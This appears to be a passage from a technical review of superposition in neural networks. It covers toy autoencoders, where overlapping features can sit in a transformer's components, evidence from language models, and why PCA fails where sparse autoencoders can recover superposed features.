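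A nonlinear decoder makes the sparsity useful. Kögler and colleagues applied the function α_1 y + α_2 tanh(α_3 y) to each output y and trained its three parameters with the weights. This lowered the error on sparse Gaussian data below 1 − 2r/π. They also derived what such a function has to work with in a large network. If the encoder comes from a random rotation and the decoder is its transpose, each output before the function behaves like

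μ_r x_i + σ_r g,

where μ_r = r√(2/π), σ_r² = r(1 − 2r/π) and g is Gaussian noise with variance 1.

This formula shows how large the gain can be. When r = ½, p = 0.01, and features are 0 or ±10, an active feature shifts its output by about 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.58. A linear decoder has an error of 0.68. If the decoder instead returns ±10 when the output exceeds 2.4 in absolute value, and 0 otherwise, the error falls to about 0.007, far below the 0.5 of principal component analysis, even though the encoder stores only bits. The formula requires a function without jumps, but a steep ramp can approximate this decoder as closely as we like.

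A three-layer decoder modeled on an iterative estimation algorithm lowered the error further. With 500 sparse Gaussian features at p = 0.3, it came close to the best error that any decoder can reach with a randomly rotated encoder. An ordinary deep decoder did not improve on the single nonlinear function, and Kögler and colleagues point out that such networks are hard to train. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that extra decoding layers do not help for dense Gaussian data.

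### Hidden ReLUs in copying and in computing

Elhage and colleagues found that a network trained to copy its input can learn to make a hidden ReLU act linearly. They added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the toy model, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and kept the ReLU at the output. When the hidden layer had biases, training made them positive, which shifted the neurons into the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Without biases, a network with enough features approximated a bias by averaging over many of them. Elhage and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of the model, because the hidden ReLU does nothing except restrict the encoder.

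The flat argument would predict this behavior if the output were linear. The best encoder would then be linear, and because the features lie between 0 and 1, a large enough bias keeps the input to every hidden ReLU positive, so the ReLUs act linearly. The argument doesn't strictly apply to their model, which has a ReLU at the output, but its hidden ReLUs also had nothing useful to compute because the task was to copy the input.

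They then changed the task to computing the absolute value of each feature, with values between −1 and 1. This does need hidden ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each feature takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features exactly. With 100 features of decreasing importance, neurons handled single features when the data were dense. On sparse data, the network used superposition to represent more features than it had neurons.

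That last result requires the output ReLU. If the output were linear, the 40 neurons would confine the 100 outputs to a 40-dimensional flat. The flat argument applies even when the target is not the input, so the total R² for 100 uncorrelated absolute values could not exceed 40. The hidden ReLUs therefore compute the absolute values, and the output ReLU filters the interference that comes from sharing neurons.

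### Linear segments inside a transformer

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps one vector for each token. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's vector separately by applying a matrix, an activation function and a second matrix in turn.

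Long linear stretches of this computation can still carry superposed features. Suppose a linear encoder W puts features in superposition and the next step multiplies the hidden layer by an invertible matrix G. A later decoder can undo G, just as it can undo the mixing of hidden units in a linear autoencoder, so the ReLU after it receives the same numbers as it would without G. Any number of linear steps can come between the encoder and the ReLU, provided they do not reduce the number of dimensions. The linear segment would gain nothing from overlap if we trained it alone to reproduce its input under squared error. Inside the network, however, the loss is computed after the ReLU, so the same segment can reduce the loss by carrying two features in one dimension.

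| Component | What reads the stored features | Nonlinear step before the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Attention, MLP and output layers | Yes, in the layers that read them |
| Residual stream | Every later layer | Yes, in the layers that read it |
| Attention values, with the pattern fixed | Later attention and MLP layers, and the output layer | Yes, but not in the value path |
| Low-rank weight factors | Whatever follows their product | Depends on where the training loss measures the error |
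| MLP layer | Its own activation function for the input, later layers for the output | Yes, including one inside the layer |
| Output layer | The softmax | Yes |

These entries follow from each component's equations. They show where superposition could lower the loss, but not whether a trained model uses it there.

**Embeddings.** The embedding matrix assigns a vector to every token. Suppose 50,000 equally frequent tokens share 1,000 dimensions. A linear decoder that tries to output 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest can explain only about 2 percent of the variance. But if the vectors all have the same length and no two coincide, choosing the token whose vector has the largest dot product with the embedding identifies every token, as it does for directions on a circle.

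The residual stream adds up layer outputs, which is a linear operation, so it cannot filter out interference. Transformers usually normalize a vector before passing it to a layer. Normalization is nonlinear, but apart from subtracting a mean it multiplies the whole vector by one number, so signal and interference grow or shrink together. Interference can therefore be filtered only at an attention score, an MLP neuron or the output layer. Elhage and colleagues regard the linear hidden layer of their toy model as an analogue of embeddings and the residual stream, because rotating the vectors in any of the three and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

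**Attention values.** An attention head computes a pattern of weights A_ts, which determine how much token t takes from token s. It then adds

Σ_s A_ts W_O W_V x_s

to the vector of token t, where x_s is the vector it reads from token s. The matrix W_V reduces that vector to the width of the head, and W_O maps the result back to the residual stream. The pattern depends on the input through a softmax, so attention as a whole is nonlinear. Once the pattern is fixed, the value path is a linear bottleneck. With a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions and a head of width 64, its matrix has rank at most 64. The pattern can give a token's vector more or less weight, but it cannot remove the interference between two features in the same vector.

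Averaging over tokens increases interference relative to the signal because it combines the tokens' active features. In the earlier example with 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, ten active features produced interference with a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. Suppose a head averages the vectors of ten tokens that share no active features, and the value path preserves all 1,000 dimensions. Each signal shrinks to 0.1, but the interference shrinks only to about 0.032. A threshold at half the signal would then give about 5,700 false positives, compared with 0.03 for a single token. A head that attends to only one token avoids this increase.

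**Low-rank factors.** To save memory or computation, engineers sometimes replace a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. This creates a linear bottleneck, and the best way to use it depends on where the error is measured. For example, a rank-1 approximation of the 2 × 2 identity matrix that keeps one feature has a squared Frobenius error of 1, the lowest possible by the Eckart–Young theorem. The opposite pair W = [1, −1] gives W^T W an error of 2. But if a ReLU follows and the inputs are the two binary features with p = 0.05, the average squared error is 0.05 for the first matrix and 0.005 for the second, so a method that compares only weights would choose the matrix with ten times the output error.

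Each neuron in an MLP layer applies an activation function to a linear readout of the residual stream, which is what filtering requires. The layer then writes its results back through a matrix, and they can overlap again until a later layer reads them. But computing new features is more demanding than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on certain families of logical tasks. Under assumptions about depth and parameters, a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs, whereas storing n such outputs can take as few as the order of log n dimensions.

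**Output layer.** The flat argument shows a limit on how well the scores can match a fixed table of targets, but cross-entropy, computed after the softmax, does not require this match. Shi and colleagues similarly note that, for hidden layers in general, a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately.

### Evidence from trained language models

Tests of superposition in trained language models are indirect, because the true features are unknown. Bereska and colleagues estimate the number of features from a sparse autoencoder. They measure each learned feature's share of the total activation, compute the entropy of these shares, and take its exponential. If four features have equal shares, the estimate is 4, and if one feature accounts for nearly all the activation, it is close to 1. They divide this estimate by the number of neurons to get the degree of superposition.

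On toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, it peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, it did not rise above 1. Bereska and colleagues think this is probably because the inputs were not sparse. That explanation fits the theory that, when features are uncorrelated, superposition helps only if they are sparse.

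The estimate depends on the quality of the sparse autoencoder behind it. Shi and colleagues describe cases where a sparse autoencoder splits one of the network's features into several, which can inflate the count. A high count also doesn't show which later component reads the features, or whether a linear readout would have been enough.

Large feature dictionaries are weaker evidence than they seem. Bereska and colleagues mention that Anthropic extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. But researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in advance, so it does not measure how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

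Neurons that respond to several unrelated features do not prove that a layer lacks room for every feature. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that random initialization, combined with regularization or noise, can produce such neurons even in layers with enough room.

Interventions give stronger evidence that a network uses a feature. Bereska and colleagues cite work in which changing the activation of a learned feature altered a model's behavior in predictable ways. To test the account of linear segments, researchers would also have to show that the segment carries more recoverable features than it has dimensions, and that a specific later nonlinear step uses them. For the value path of attention and for low-rank factors, the case for superposition is still an inference from the architecture.

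### Consequences for analysis tools

Principal component analysis, a natural first tool for studying a hidden layer, cannot give each superposed feature its own component. The hidden vectors have m entries, so their covariance matrix has m perpendicular eigenvectors, which are the principal components. If there are more than m features, some will have no component. Features whose directions overlap also cannot all be components, because the components are perpendicular.

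The principal components may not match any of the features. If uncorrelated features have equal variance v, the covariance matrix of the hidden layer is vWW^T. For five feature directions of length 1 arranged as a regular pentagon, this equals 2.5v times the identity matrix. The variance is then the same in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular axes is an equally valid set of principal components. When the features are sparse, a plot of the hidden vectors would show five spikes, but their directions can't be recovered from the covariance matrix.

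*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* gives another example, using data with a hidden direction that, in some settings, is unrelated to the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. In those settings, a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit learns nothing about that direction, no matter how much data it receives.

Finding features one at a time and removing each from the data has a similar problem. Elhage and colleagues note that this works without superposition but fails with it, even when the researcher knows a true feature direction. For example, a layer might store three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Removing everything along the first direction leaves a line on which the other two point in opposite directions. Removing that line leaves nothing, so the procedure ends after two steps even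 though there are three features.

PCA may still work on narrow sets of inputs, because in the toy model, features that occur together get nearly perpendicular directions when there are enough dimensions. If language models share this property, PCA could separate the features active in one kind of text. Elhage and colleagues caution that this would not be enough to support claims about a model's behavior on all inputs.

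A sparse autoencoder can return more directions than the layer has dimensions. The version that Bereska and colleagues use turns a hidden vector h into a longer list of values and then rebuilds h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), h' = W_dec z.

Training minimizes |h − h'|² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z. Because the middle layer is wider than the input, the reconstructions need not lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, and a linear encoder could rebuild h perfectly. The nonlinearity is there to make z sparse.

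In the triangle example, let the decoder's columns be the three directions of length 1, and suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1, so h = w_1. The dot products of h with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. An encoder with a ReLU returns z = (1, 0, 0), which rebuilds h exactly and has a penalty of 1. A linear encoder can multiply the dot products by 2/3 and return (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which also rebuilds h exactly, but the penalty is 4/3 and all three features seem to be active. No linear encoder without a constant can rebuild h exactly for all three single-feature inputs with a lower average penalty. Adding a constant of 1/3 to each value would give the correct z for these inputs, but the encoder would then return (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) when h = 0.

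Like the decoder in the toy model, the encoder of a sparse autoencoder thus reads features out of a layer where they overlap. Cowsik and colleagues analyzed this kind of readout in large toy models where all the features are alike. In one trained network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the weights multiplied each feature by about 1.29 and the bias was about −0.18. An output whose own feature is inactive is therefore zero unless the interference exceeds about 0.14 on the scale of the features. This filtering distorts the signal, since without interference a feature value of 0.3 comes out as 0.21 and a value of 1 as 1.11.

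Cowsik and colleagues also argue that, in this setting, replacing the ReLU with any other function that acts on each output separately, or with a rule that keeps only selected outputs, can reduce the error by at most a constant factor. They take this as evidence against a large class of proposed improvements to sparse autoencoders. But the toy network trains its encoder and decoder together, whereas a sparse autoencoder must infer the feature directions from the activations of a network that is already trained. Better activation functions or selection rules could still help with that, and the argument does not cover decoders that search for a sparse explanation of each hidden vector.
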